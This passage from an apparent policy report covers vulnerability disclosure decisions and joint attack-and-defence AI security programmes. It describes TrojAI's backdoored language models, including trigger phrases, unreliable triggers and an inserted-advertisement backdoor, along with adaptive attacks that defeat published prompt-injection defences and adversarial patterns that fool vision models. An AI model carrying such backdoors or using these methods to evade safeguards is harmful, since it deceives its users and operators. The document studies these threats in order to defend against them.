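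An army can therefore use the printed sheets and still protect its own vehicles, as long as it can repair them secretly. The equities decision is then mainly about everyone else, such as allies with similar vehicles or a farmer whose tractor uses a similar model. The repair becomes harder to keep secret as more suppliers and crews learn about it, and the enemy could capture a repaired vehicle.

### How often do two parties find the same flaw?

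Estimates of p start from the rediscovery rate, which is how often someone else independently finds a flaw an agency already knows about. The best-known estimates differ by a factor of about three.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits from a private seller. The flaws lasted almost seven years on average, and Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders would publicly reveal only about 5.7 per cent of a typical stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of more than 4,300 flaws in products such as browsers and phone software, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

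The difference makes sense given what each study counted. Professional sellers look for flaws that others will miss, while researchers who report bugs in a popular browser may be searching the same code with the same tools for the same reward. Neither study could observe what an enemy finds and keeps secret. An enemy can also get a flaw without rediscovering it, as EternalBlue's theft showed. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them, and suggested that the group might have copied them from an attack it had observed.

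Some decisions are the same under either estimate. With full repair, and benefits and losses measured over one year, the government should disclose a flaw when L/B is greater than 1/p. If the chance is 5.7 per cent, that means disclosing when the possible loss is more than about 18 times the benefit. If it is 20 per cent, the threshold is five times the benefit. The estimates therefore lead to different decisions only for flaws with ratios between five and about 18. Under either estimate, the board should keep the flaw in the example above, which has a ratio of four, and disclose any flaw with a ratio of 50.

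### Has AI raised the rate?

There are good theoretical reasons to expect AI to raise the overlap. If AI gave Brian a hundred times as much testing in Anderson's example, his chance of finding any given bug within a year would rise from 1 per cent to about 63 per cent. With the same help, Paddy would find about 100 bugs, and Brian would still miss about 37 of them. Both sides might also use similar models that notice similar mistakes, which would raise the overlap further.

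Attackers have started to use these tools. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* discusses a May 2026 Google report on the first known case of hackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day.

Evidence about overlap is much weaker. In Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a commentator from Xint, a security company, reports that its team reproduced flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model and found 12 more in the same code. Xint apparently already knew about the Mythos findings, so it did not rediscover them independently. The 12 others might suggest that different tools find different bugs. Xint also has an interest in promoting what it can find.

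A flaw in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, is more suggestive. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, researchers found it and related flaws with the help of AI models and privately told PHP's maintainers in August 2026, who spent two months on a fix. Amazon saw someone try to exploit the flaws four days before publication. That person may have found them independently or learned of them through a leak. Nobody appears to have published a measured rediscovery rate for AI-assisted searches, so how much p has risen is uncertain.

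### When does disclosure help defenders?

Within days of the PHP fix, attackers were using the flaws to break into systems in several countries. The disclosure probably still helped defenders on balance, because the maintainers had a fix ready and the NSA told organisations that couldn't install it immediately to take their websites offline.

Most published flaws do much less harm. The Times Leader editorial cites a Google finding that hackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026. Agencies shouldn't use that figure as p, because they will mostly want to keep flaws that are unusually useful.

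*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, sets out a more general way to think about disclosure. In their framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on how much it adds to what they would have learned anyway and how well they can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether it leads anyone to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get people to adopt it. Software security has strong norms in favour of disclosure partly because these conditions often favour defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same norms suit AI research, where solutions may be harder to find and spread.

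In the model above, their questions about attackers concern how much disclosure raises p, and their questions about defenders concern r. Publishing the exact design of the printed sheets could raise p a lot but do little for r, so an agency might disclose only the type of mistake the vehicle makes.

Even without a repair, a published warning can be useful to operators, especially if attackers are likely to find the weakness soon anyway.

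### Do these processes cover AI models?

Neither the American charter of 2017 nor the British outline of 2018 mentions AI models. The American definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses in an information system or its components. This is broad enough to include a vehicle's vision model, but applying it to one would be awkward.

A flaw must be new and not publicly known to enter the American process. The general weakness would not qualify, because everyone in the field knows that altered images can fool vision models. The particular pattern on the printed sheets might qualify, but an enemy could use any other pattern that works. The vehicle could therefore be unsafe even if no one else is likely to print identical sheets. The board would have to estimate the chance that someone else will find any attack that the same repair would prevent.

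The charter also excludes the misuse of available features, and systems that have no security features by design. An agency that wanted to avoid a review could argue that a model misled by a strange image is working as designed. Even if the board took the case and voted to disclose, it might have nobody suitable to tell. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, may be running in thousands of products that its developer doesn't know about. Since model flaws are hard to patch, r may be low even when everyone cooperates.

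If SABER's red team reports a flaw to the ground vehicle's builders, there may be no zero-day left to review, because the maker already knows about the flaw. The government could still use the attack against other people's vehicles, so whoever runs such a programme might decide in advance who will consider the interests of allies and civilian manufacturers with similar models.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate", using existing channels. It did not explain how agencies should weigh sharing a vulnerability against keeping it for offensive use.

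*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, complained that the June 2026 executive order on classified testing of AI models did not cover how vulnerabilities found by AI would reach defenders. The government has since created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks reports of these vulnerabilities, removes duplicates and passes them to software makers. The Treasury, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War (the Pentagon) manage it together (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though Gold Eagle might help organisations decide what to patch first.

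Gold Eagle is for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, so an attack on a vision model would not obviously belong there. Its management also raises the familiar conflict between exploiting weaknesses and repairing them, because companies that volunteer information about their flaws may wonder whether the Pentagon's own hackers will see it before the patch is ready.

In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) and Jason Healey, both former officials, argue that the VEP itself must change to handle the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws. A board that votes on individual cases could cope with the few dozen disclosures of 2023. The Times Leader editorial says that more than 129,000 verified flaws were found under Anthropic's Project Glasswing in about four months. If the government found flaws at anything like that rate, it would need to disclose most of them by default and discuss only the few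 it badly wanted to keep secret.

Private companies now also make some of these decisions. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Glasswing as Anthropic's attempt to build a private-sector equities process. Anthropic chose which partners could use its model, and so who could find and repair flaws first. It has no military that wants to exploit those flaws, which removes one conflict of interest, but its customers and competitors may create others. No government board reviews its choices.

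## What have programmes that fund attack and defence together achieved?

Three US research programmes have paid for both attack and defence work and published much of it. DARPA's GARD funded defences for AI models and tested them against known attacks. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, in which one group hid backdoors in models and other groups tried to detect them. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in ordinary software. All three produced tools that outsiders can use, and two published measurements of how well the defence worked. There is much less evidence on whether any deployed system is safer as a result.

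### GARD: defences against known attacks

By 2019, researchers had repeatedly published defences that stopped one attack but failed against the next. DARPA's call for bids, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), asked for defences against whole classes of attack and excluded work aimed solely at specific attacks. For example, teaching the ground vehicle's vision model to ignore one particular printed sheet would not have qualified.

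DARPA planned a four-year programme in which several teams would work on theory and defences, while another built a testbed, which is software for running many attacks against many defences under the same conditions. Because DARPA wanted objective results, no organisation could both build the testbed and work on theory and defences. A government evaluator designed the tests, and every phase had to include at least one physical-world test.

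DARPA put new attacks out of scope, so the evaluation team supplied published ones. The team would adapt these to each test, for instance by turning a digital attack into a physical one, and add more as other researchers published them. This gave every defence the same test, but a library of published attacks may not include the adaptive attack that a well-informed enemy would design.

DARPA's two main scores compare a model's accuracy in four situations:

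- N is its accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- P is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The scores are:

Defence figure of merit = (M − P)/(N − P)

Improvement over the existing defence = (M − P)/(B − P)

Suppose a vision model classifies 90 per cent of images correctly, but only 10 per cent under attack. An existing defence raises that to 38 per cent and a new one to 66 per cent. The new defence has recovered 56 of the 80 points that the attack took away, so its figure of merit is 0.7. The existing defence recovered 28 points, so the improvement is 2. DARPA wanted both scores to rise from phase to phase:

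| Phase | Images: figure of merit / improvement | Sound and video: figure of merit / improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0.3 / 1.3 | Above 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | Above 0.7 / 2 | Above 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | Above 0.95 / 3 | Above 0.95 / 100 |

The final target for sound and video, a defence 100 times as good as the existing one, is strange. Even a defence that recovers all the lost accuracy can meet it only if the existing one recovers 1 per cent or less. DARPA may have assumed that there was no decent defence to compare with, since in 2019 it knew of no physical attacks on audio models, or defences against them.

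DARPA does not appear to have published final scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the teams came. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, called the programme's defences "state-of-the-art". Even if they are the best available, they could still fail often.

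### What GARD left behind

The tools are easier to assess. DARPA (2021) released four main resources from the programme:

- Armory is the testbed.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library of attacks and defences. It existed before GARD, which paid to develop it further.
- APRICOT is a set of images for studying printed patterns that mislead object detectors in the real world.
- A collection from Google contains deliberately broken defences, on which researchers can practise finding the faults.

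The broken defences are a clever idea, because someone who has taken apart a few bad defences may be less easily fooled by their own. Many researchers had believed that their defences worked against a range of attacks, then found that a small change to the attack defeated them.

GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, described its division of labour in the Open Source Initiative podcast *How to secure AI systems*. The programme had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the algorithms, while companies such as IBM, MITRE and Two Six did most of the testing work. Exceptions included the defence team that Intel led with the Georgia Institute of Technology (Intel, 2020). ART is for people who build AI systems, and Armory is for people who test them, whether they work for the developer or a customer.

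Draper didn't expect any defence to last forever. He hoped that many developers would adopt ART, so that when somebody found a defence against a new attack, everyone could install it quickly. He also wanted civilian developers to have the tools because, he argued, an enemy could paralyse a city by making its driverless cars crash, without attacking any military system. This is a good argument for openness, and it also applies to SABER's findings if civilian cars share the weaknesses of a military vehicle's vision model.

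By March 2024, DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for use across the armed forces. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. The transfer alone isn't evidence that anyone has put a GARD defence into a vehicle.

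SABER covers attacks on military systems, a subject GARD excluded. It does not continue GARD's defence research, and its first known contracts began in February 2026, after GARD was due to end. DARPA has therefore funded both attack and defence over the years, but a SABER attacker who stops the ground vehicle can't pass the problem to a GARD team.

### TrojAI: hidden backdoors and blind tests

TrojAI began in 2020 and dealt with the risk that a model trained by someone else contains a backdoor, when the buyer can't inspect the training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how the contractors tried to detect such backdoors and, later, to remove them.

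A test team played the attacker, producing 19,264 models for the official rounds, about half of them with backdoors. NIST ran the tests, with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. Four contracted groups of companies and universities built the detectors. They could practise on some of the models, then had to submit their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran offline on models the groups had never seen.

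NIST withheld the test models from the contractors, although sending them would have been simpler, because people might then have done part of the detection by hand. The programme was meant to produce a detector that a buyer could use without help from its inventors.

Making a fair test took a lot of work. A badly trained model that often mistakes one road sign for another can look as if it has a backdoor, so the test team had to make its models accurate and reasonably resistant to ordinary adversarial examples. It left another 28,235 models out of the official rounds, either because they fell short of its standards or it had more than it needed. A defence team making its own test models would have had less time to build detectors.

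The backdoors became harder to detect over time. In the first rounds, a coloured shape on a road sign made the model misread the sign. In later rounds, the shape worked only in a certain place or colour, or the trigger was a filter that tinted the whole picture. Detectors that looked for a small suspicious patch worked less well against the filter. The test team then moved on to models that handle text, detect objects, control simulated agents or recognise malicious software, and finally to large language models.

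### How well the detectors worked

Two approaches dominated. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and did well on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor can be too faint to detect. Trigger inversion uses the model's behaviour to reconstruct the pattern that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two, particularly as the models grew.

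The programme's main score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more likely to be backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. One method reached 0.99 in a round on models that detect malicious PDF files. In the language-model round of April 2024, four teams' best detectors scored 1.

That round was easier than it sounds. The test set had only 12 models, and the backdoors were fixed phrases that produced fixed responses. Each trigger phrase appeared so often in training that the model would reveal it. If the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", the model would complete the phrase when given the word "mercury".

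The test team later tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. In the official round, every trigger had to work more than 95 per cent of the time, but none in the new set did. Some detectors did much worse, and the lowest score was about the level of guessing. Yet in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had made little difference, with a median loss of less than 0.05. A good score in one round was therefore a poor predictor of how well a detector would work when the attacker changed the backdoor slightly.

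An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If a trigger works one time in five and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries it ten times has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker might even prefer an unreliable backdoor, since it needs fewer poisoned examples and may be harder to notice.

For a later language-model round, the test team made the response less predictable. The model answered the user's question correctly and then moved on to an advertisement for a fictional product. It could write new advertisements to suit the question, so a detector couldn't search for a fixed response.

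In a separate experiment, the test team trained simple classifiers to recognise from a language model's internal signals when a backdoor was active. The classifiers learned from examples of the trigger, which a buyer wouldn't have, but their scores still depended heavily on a seemingly minor choice by the attacker. The scores averaged 0.998 if the model had learned to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 if the response could come anywhere later.

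Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models, because a model can pick up weaknesses from ordinary training data. If most of the cows in its training images are on grass, for example, it may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker can exploit this much like a planted backdoor. Alarms over these "natural" trojans could still be useful to the vehicle's operator, because it hardly matters whether an enemy planted the weakness or discovered it.

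### From detection to repair

In 2024 TrojAI added rounds on repairing backdoored models, because throwing away every suspicious model would be expensive. Repairs are scored by fidelity, which is the share of the backdoor's success rate that the repair removes multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that the model keeps. If a repair cuts the success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

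This suits an operator's needs better than SABER's score, which falls when someone repairs the vehicle. The fidelity score also prevents a team from doing well by wrecking the model to disable the backdoor.

One team compared three ways to neutralise backdoors in image classifiers. Pruning removes suspicious parts of the model, rejection refuses suspicious inputs, and correction adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs:

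| Method | Backdoor still works | Accuracy on clean images, backdoored models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning | 24% | 71% | 0.52 |
| Rejection | 20% | 84% | 0.79 |
| Correction | 7% | 96% | 0.97 |

These correction results are impressive, but the conditions favoured the method. The team developed it on 288 road-sign classifiers from an earlier round, half of which had known backdoors, and gave it 300 clean reference images. In another test, using reference images from a different domain raised the backdoor's success rate from about 18 to 29 per cent. An army with one suspicious vision model and no collection of similar poisoned models might get worse results.

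Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure that nothing remains. They are even more pessimistic about large language models, which have too many possible inputs and triggers for the older detection methods to work. They think organisations that use AI for important work should have a dedicated red team or certification body, and combine several safeguards instead of relying on one detector.

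They also found that detectors tended to fit the peculiarities of one round and needed a lot of adjustment for the next. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, although the gains didn't always extend to other unseen models. This modestly supports a joint programme with several independent defence teams, because one manager can require all of them to submit compatible software.

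The report isn't an independent evaluation, because most of its authors took part in the programme. It does admit that many early rounds used simple attacks, that work on more advanced ones was limited, and that fewer outsiders took part than the organisers had hoped.

IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard, and the test team released its data sets and much of its software. Reese and colleagues say that the data sets have become a standard in AI safety research. Before the programme ended, its manager claimed in AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that it had a large influence on science. Influence on research is plausible, but we can't tell from either claim how many buyers run a TrojAI detector before they install a model. Reese and colleagues felt that TrojAI was ending too soon, and expected other IARPA and DARPA programmes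 to continue its work.

### The AI Cyber Challenge: credit for repair

Contestants in the AI Cyber Challenge built AI systems that search ordinary programs for flaws and write patches without human help. The challenge does not test the security of AI itself, so its results are little guide to repairing the vehicle's vision model. They do show what can happen when a programme gives the same team credit for both finding and repairing flaws.

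DARPA ran the two-year contest with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the systems of seven finalist teams searched about 54 million lines of code for flaws. Each system did both the attacker's job of finding and proving a flaw and the defender's job of repairing it, and the organisers scored the results.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the scoring prioritised writing patches quickly and analysing bug reports. The winner, Team Atlanta, did best at matching patches to flaws and had the highest rate of accurate submissions. A system that only found flaws would have missed much of what the contest rewarded.

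DARPA reported a large improvement between the semifinal and the final a year later:

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

DARPA's text at one point describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, but it is a share of all 63. The teams repaired about 80 per cent of the 54 flaws they found. If the semifinal figures are also shares of all the flaws, the teams repaired about 68 per cent of those they found in 2024. So they became better at both finding and repairing flaws, though most of the increase in repairs came from finding more flaws.

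The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws. This is probably the more persuasive result, since planted flaws may be easier to find than those that experienced programmers have overlooked for years. It is also less complete, because nobody knows how many real flaws the code contained, so the success rate is unknown, and the maintainers still had to check and install the patches.

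The average patch took 45 minutes, and the teams spent about $152 per task. DARPA compares this with the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison slightly favours the automated systems, because the $152 presumably leaves out the cost of building them and companies pay rewards only for successes. Many software projects could still afford to try such a system at that price.

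Andrew Carney, who manages the programme, sees evidence that finding a flaw may help a system write the patch, even where other automatic methods struggle. This makes sense, because a system that has just triggered a flaw already has the input that triggered it and can run that input again on the repaired program. This is one of the better arguments for giving both tasks to the same team, at least when a machine can check the repair in minutes. The equivalent check on the vehicle would need the printed sheets, a slope and a test driver.

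The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that built their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure. Four of the seven systems were available as open source on the day of the results, and DARPA promised the rest within weeks, along with the contest's data. Paying for adoption was sensible, but these plans and incentives date from August 2025 and don't show how many maintainers use the systems now.

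### Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research

The UK government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024. It brings together the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute, two government departments, the intelligence agencies and Plexal, which works with industry. It aims to speed up the sale of new AI security products and asks companies for real examples of weaknesses in their AI systems.

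On its website, Plexal defines AI security as defending AI models and the systems around them. This suggests that LASR exists for protection, but a protective programme can still include attack research, as TrojAI's test team showed. LASR's partners have said little in public about how they divide people or money between attack and defence, or who tests whose work. These arrangements matter more in LASR than in GARD or TrojAI, because companies that tell LASR about their weaknesses face the same problem of trust as those that report flaws to the NCSC.

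### Comparing the programmes

The table sets out who did what in the four programmes, and what is known about the outcome:

| | GARD | TrojAI | AI Cyber Challenge | LASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Models for images, sound and video | Models that may contain backdoors | Ordinary software | AI systems |
| Attackers | An evaluation team, using published attacks | A test team led by NIST | Organisers planted flaws, and the contestants' systems found them | Not public |
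| Defenders | Universities and companies | Four groups of contractors | The same contestants' systems | Not public |
| Scorers | A government evaluator | NIST | The organisers | Not public |
| Main measured result | No final scores known | From perfect to guesswork, depending on the backdoor | 43 of 63 planted flaws repaired | None known |
| Released | Testbed, toolbox, images and training material | Models, test software and leaderboard | Contestants' systems and contest data | Not known |
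| Known use | The Pentagon's AI office received some tools | Researchers use the data sets | Prizes for adoption, but no count of users | Not known |

The results in this table can't be used to rank the programmes, because repairing 68 per cent of planted software flaws, distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones and slowing a vehicle down are not comparable achievements. The funding figures are just as hard to compare. GARD's $10 million was the amount requested for one year, and the AI Cyber Challenge's $8.5 million in top prizes excludes the cost of running the contest.

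These programmes are better evidence for shared funding with independent testers than for letting one team attack and judge its own defences. GARD and TrojAI funded attack and defence together but kept the attackers and defenders in separate teams. Only the AI Cyber Challenge gave both tasks to the same contestants, and even there the organisers planted the flaws and did the scoring.

Testing whether joint funding leads to more repairs would require a matched attack-only programme. Both programmes would receive the same vehicle, the same budget and equally good attackers. One would spend everything on attacks and leave the builders to pay for repairs, while the other would split its budget between attack and repair. A year or two later, a new red team could attack both vehicles and compare how much each slowed down. Nobody appears to have done this. SABER is the obvious attack-only candidate,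 but no joint programme is known to be working on the same vehicles.

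## Do researchers neglect defence, and can they test their own defences?

Researchers publish more attacks on AI systems than defences, at least at security conferences. This could mean that they neglect defence, though the number of papers is a poor guide to money or effort. There is better evidence that many published defences work much less well than their inventors reported. This gives funders a good reason to pay for independent attacks on defences, but they can do so within a joint programme.

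### Counting the papers

In a May 2026 study, Zhang labelled the works cited in 16 systematic reviews, each on one topic in AI security or privacy, as attack, defence or other. Zhang based each label on the work's title and the review's description of it, and used the abstract if those left any doubt. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

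The ratio depended heavily on where the papers appeared. Security venues published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, or 2.10 to 1. The ratio at AI venues was only 1.12 to 1 overall, but it varied widely among them. Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML published slightly more defence than attack papers, while CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, published more than four attack papers for every defence paper.

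Zhang also counted the attack and defence papers in other surveys. The ratio of attack to defence papers averaged 2.15 across the 15 surveys where Zhang could compute it.

However, averaging the surveys' ratios exaggerates the lean towards attack. Suppose one survey cites five attack papers and one defence paper, and another cites one attack paper and five defence papers. Together they cite six of each, but their ratios of attack to defence are 5 and 0.2, which average 2.6. Together, the 15 surveys cite 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers, a ratio of 1.68 to 1. Zhang's table also includes a survey on making models forget particular data, with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers but no ratio. Including it lowers the overall ratio to 1.45 to 1.

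### How much depends on the choice of reviews

The 16 reviews differ so much that a single one can change the result considerably. This table uses Zhang's counts for each review. Except in the first row, a paper counts once for each review that cites it.

| Reviews included | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16, duplicates kept | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
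| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

The review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. The review of certified robustness, which covers defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 162 defence papers and 19 attack papers. Reviewers mostly cite work on the topic they are reviewing, so a different set of topics could have produced a noticeably different total.

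The reviews still lean towards attack after all these changes, and the median review cites about 1.8 attack papers for each defence paper. Zhang's text says that 11 of the 16 reviews lean towards attack, but the table shows 12, so the text slightly understates the imbalance.

Other counts also show more research on attack than on defence. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 72 per cent focused on attack and 28 per cent on defence, or about 2.6 to 1. This is better evidence about security conferences than Zhang's, because it doesn't depend on what the writers of reviews chose to cite.

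The ratio also varies by topic. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) surveyed more than 80 papers, of which about 54 per cent covered only attacks, 35 per cent only defences and 11 per cent both. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of 3.9 to 1 for 85 papers on AI agents published between 2023 and 2025.

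### Does a shortage of papers mean neglect?

Nobody knows what the right ratio is, and Zhang doesn't claim that it is 1 to 1. Citations in reviews measure neither funding nor the total amount of research. They miss work that companies keep private, as well as recent papers that reviewers haven't had time to cite.

Paper counts also give a cheap paper the same weight as an expensive one. If a defence paper costs twice as much as an attack paper, Zhang's 518 defence papers cost as much as 1,036 attack papers, and defence received about 62 per cent of the money despite producing fewer papers. The factor of two is invented, but Zhang also believes that defences tend to cost more.

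There could be too many attack papers and still too little useful attack research. Only 20 per cent of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues examined included experiments on real machine-learning systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which draws on a survey of 271 practitioners, concludes that researchers often assume attackers know more than they usually would. Much the same complaints led DARPA to create SABER. A test on a moving vehicle in the rain could be worth funding even if another laboratory attack on a vision model might add little.

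Zhang's figures are therefore a reason to ask what a new attack programme would add, but they don't show that a funder should refuse to pay for one.

### Why attacks may be easier to publish

Zhang attributes the imbalance partly to the heavier burden of proof on defences. Attackers also find it easier to do something new, because each new AI product is another target and a known method may be enough to break it. After the GPT models appeared, for example, researchers rushed to publish ways of telling whether a text had been in a language model's training data. Many of those papers relied on weak or flawed tests.

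Researchers can often choose conditions that favour their attack. For example, attacks that reconstruct private data from a model's training updates tend to work best when each update comes from a single example. Someone who proposes a defence has to show that it works in more realistic conditions and leaves the model useful.

Universities are also badly placed to do the expensive engineering that many defences need, and companies have little reason to publish the defences they build. Defences can interfere with each other. For example, making a model harder to mislead might make its training data easier to extract. A published defence can lose its value as soon as somebody breaks it, but an attack may stay famous even after developers have fixed the flaw.

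These explanations are plausible, but Zhang inferred them from the reviews without measuring how conferences treat the two kinds of paper. Comparing acceptance rates for attack and defence papers of similar quality would help test them. If the rates were equal, the imbalance would come from what researchers choose to study and submit. For example, security conferences may publish more attacks because researchers who enjoy breaking systems submit their work there.

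Some researchers want novelty to count most. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), which deals with attacks on anonymised data, argues that conferences shouldn't reject a new and interesting attack because its risk looks low. The paper's reasoning is that the attack might inspire a dangerous one later, which researchers should find before criminals do. This is a reasonable way to encourage discovery, but it also rewards researchers for findings that may give an operator nothing to act on.

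### Should attack research come first?

Zhang takes seriously the objection that security may currently need an attack-heavy field. Researchers can't build good defences until they know how systems fail, and premature defences may be weak or misleading. Attack research can also show that a threat is less serious than people believed, as one of the 16 reviews did for some attacks on private training data.

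Zhang replies that researchers have studied some threats for years, including altered images and model theft. Another attack of these kinds is probably worth less than a better defence. Zhang accepts that newer subjects may still need mostly attack research. AI agents could be one such subject, since the review of 85 papers found a fourteen-fold difference in coverage between attacks on what agents perceive and attacks on the actions they take.

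Zhang also argues that the gap should have narrowed as the field matured, but that it widened between 2017 and 2022. This is less convincing, because the gap is a difference in the number of papers and would widen even if attack and defence papers grew at the same rate. If researchers publish 50 attack and 40 defence papers one year, and 500 and 400 a few years later, the gap grows from 10 to 100 while the ratio stays at 1.25. The share of defence papers in each year would be a better test.

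### Or is deployment the real shortage?

The other objection is that existing defences need to reach products. Zhang partly agrees and would extend the support to deployment engineering, secure hardware and repairs based on red-team findings, but still wants more public defence research.

Weak demand may be part of the problem. Apruzzese and colleagues describe several surveys and interviews from 2020 to 2022 in which most practitioners gave attacks on AI models a low priority. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, asked why he should prioritise such attacks when many attacks that were more common already got past detection. A developer who thinks like this won't install a defence just because a university has published it.

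Attitudes may have changed since 2022, as companies have connected language models to email, files and payments. But weak demand would affect any funder that relies on developers to adopt its results, whether its programme is joint or defence-only.

### Outsiders retest published defences

Operators need to know which defences work, but the inventors' own results are often a bad guide. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the inventors had reported almost no successful attacks.

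The problem is not new. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that researchers in 2018 traced the apparent strength of a family of image-classifier defences to faulty tests, and that others found in 2024 that inventors had similarly overstated how well their privacy defences worked.

The twelve defences weren't a random sample, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. Nasr and colleagues also allowed themselves more computing power than a casual attacker would have. They acknowledge that filters they defeated can still stop unsophisticated attacks, and an operator might reasonably install one for that purpose. It would be dangerous, though, to trust the filter against a determined opponent just because its inventor reported an attack success rate near zero.

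A much larger review suggests that weak testing is common. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) examined 183 papers on defences against backdoors. Only about 58 per cent considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. More than 73 per cent used one of two collections of tiny, simple images, while only about 20 per cent used ImageNet, a large collection of realistic photographs.

Abad and colleagues then tested a selection of these defences. Several did well on the simple images, but on ImageNet only one both stopped the backdoors and kept the models accurate. The rest either let the attacks through or severely reduced the model's accuracy. A defence that its inventor tested on small images may therefore not protect a vehicle's vision model.

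Their figures also complicate Zhang's comparison of conferences. About 67 per cent of papers on backdoor defences at security conferences considered an adaptive attacker, against 55 per cent at AI conferences. AI conferences published 133 of these papers and security conferences 48. AI conferences may therefore look more welcoming to defence research partly because they ask for less evidence, though the figures cover only one kind of defence.

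Defences sometimes hold up when other researchers retest them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an independent test of Progent, a defence that controls an AI agent's actions from outside the language model. Attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time before the testers adapted them and 2.6 per cent afterwards. The results are preliminary and come from a sample of three, so they are weak evidence that the defence is strong. Progent's inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, which shows that inventors can test their own work seriously.

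### More defences or better tests?

A funder might prefer better tests to more defences. For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that researchers propose 100 defences, of which 20 would hold up in use. The inventors' own tests pass all 20, but also half of the 80 weak ones. An operator would then be choosing among 60 defences that passed, only a third of which work.

If the funder doubles the number of proposals, 120 defences pass and 40 of them work, which is still a third. If it instead pays for independent tests that let through only a tenth of the weak defences, 28 of the original 100 pass and 20 of them work, or 71 per cent.

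The example favours testing because it already includes 20 good defences. If a problem has no good defence, better tests would only confirm that, and the funder would have to pay for new ideas. Prompt injection may be closer to that situation than many inventors' results suggest.

### A strong attack can still produce a misleading score

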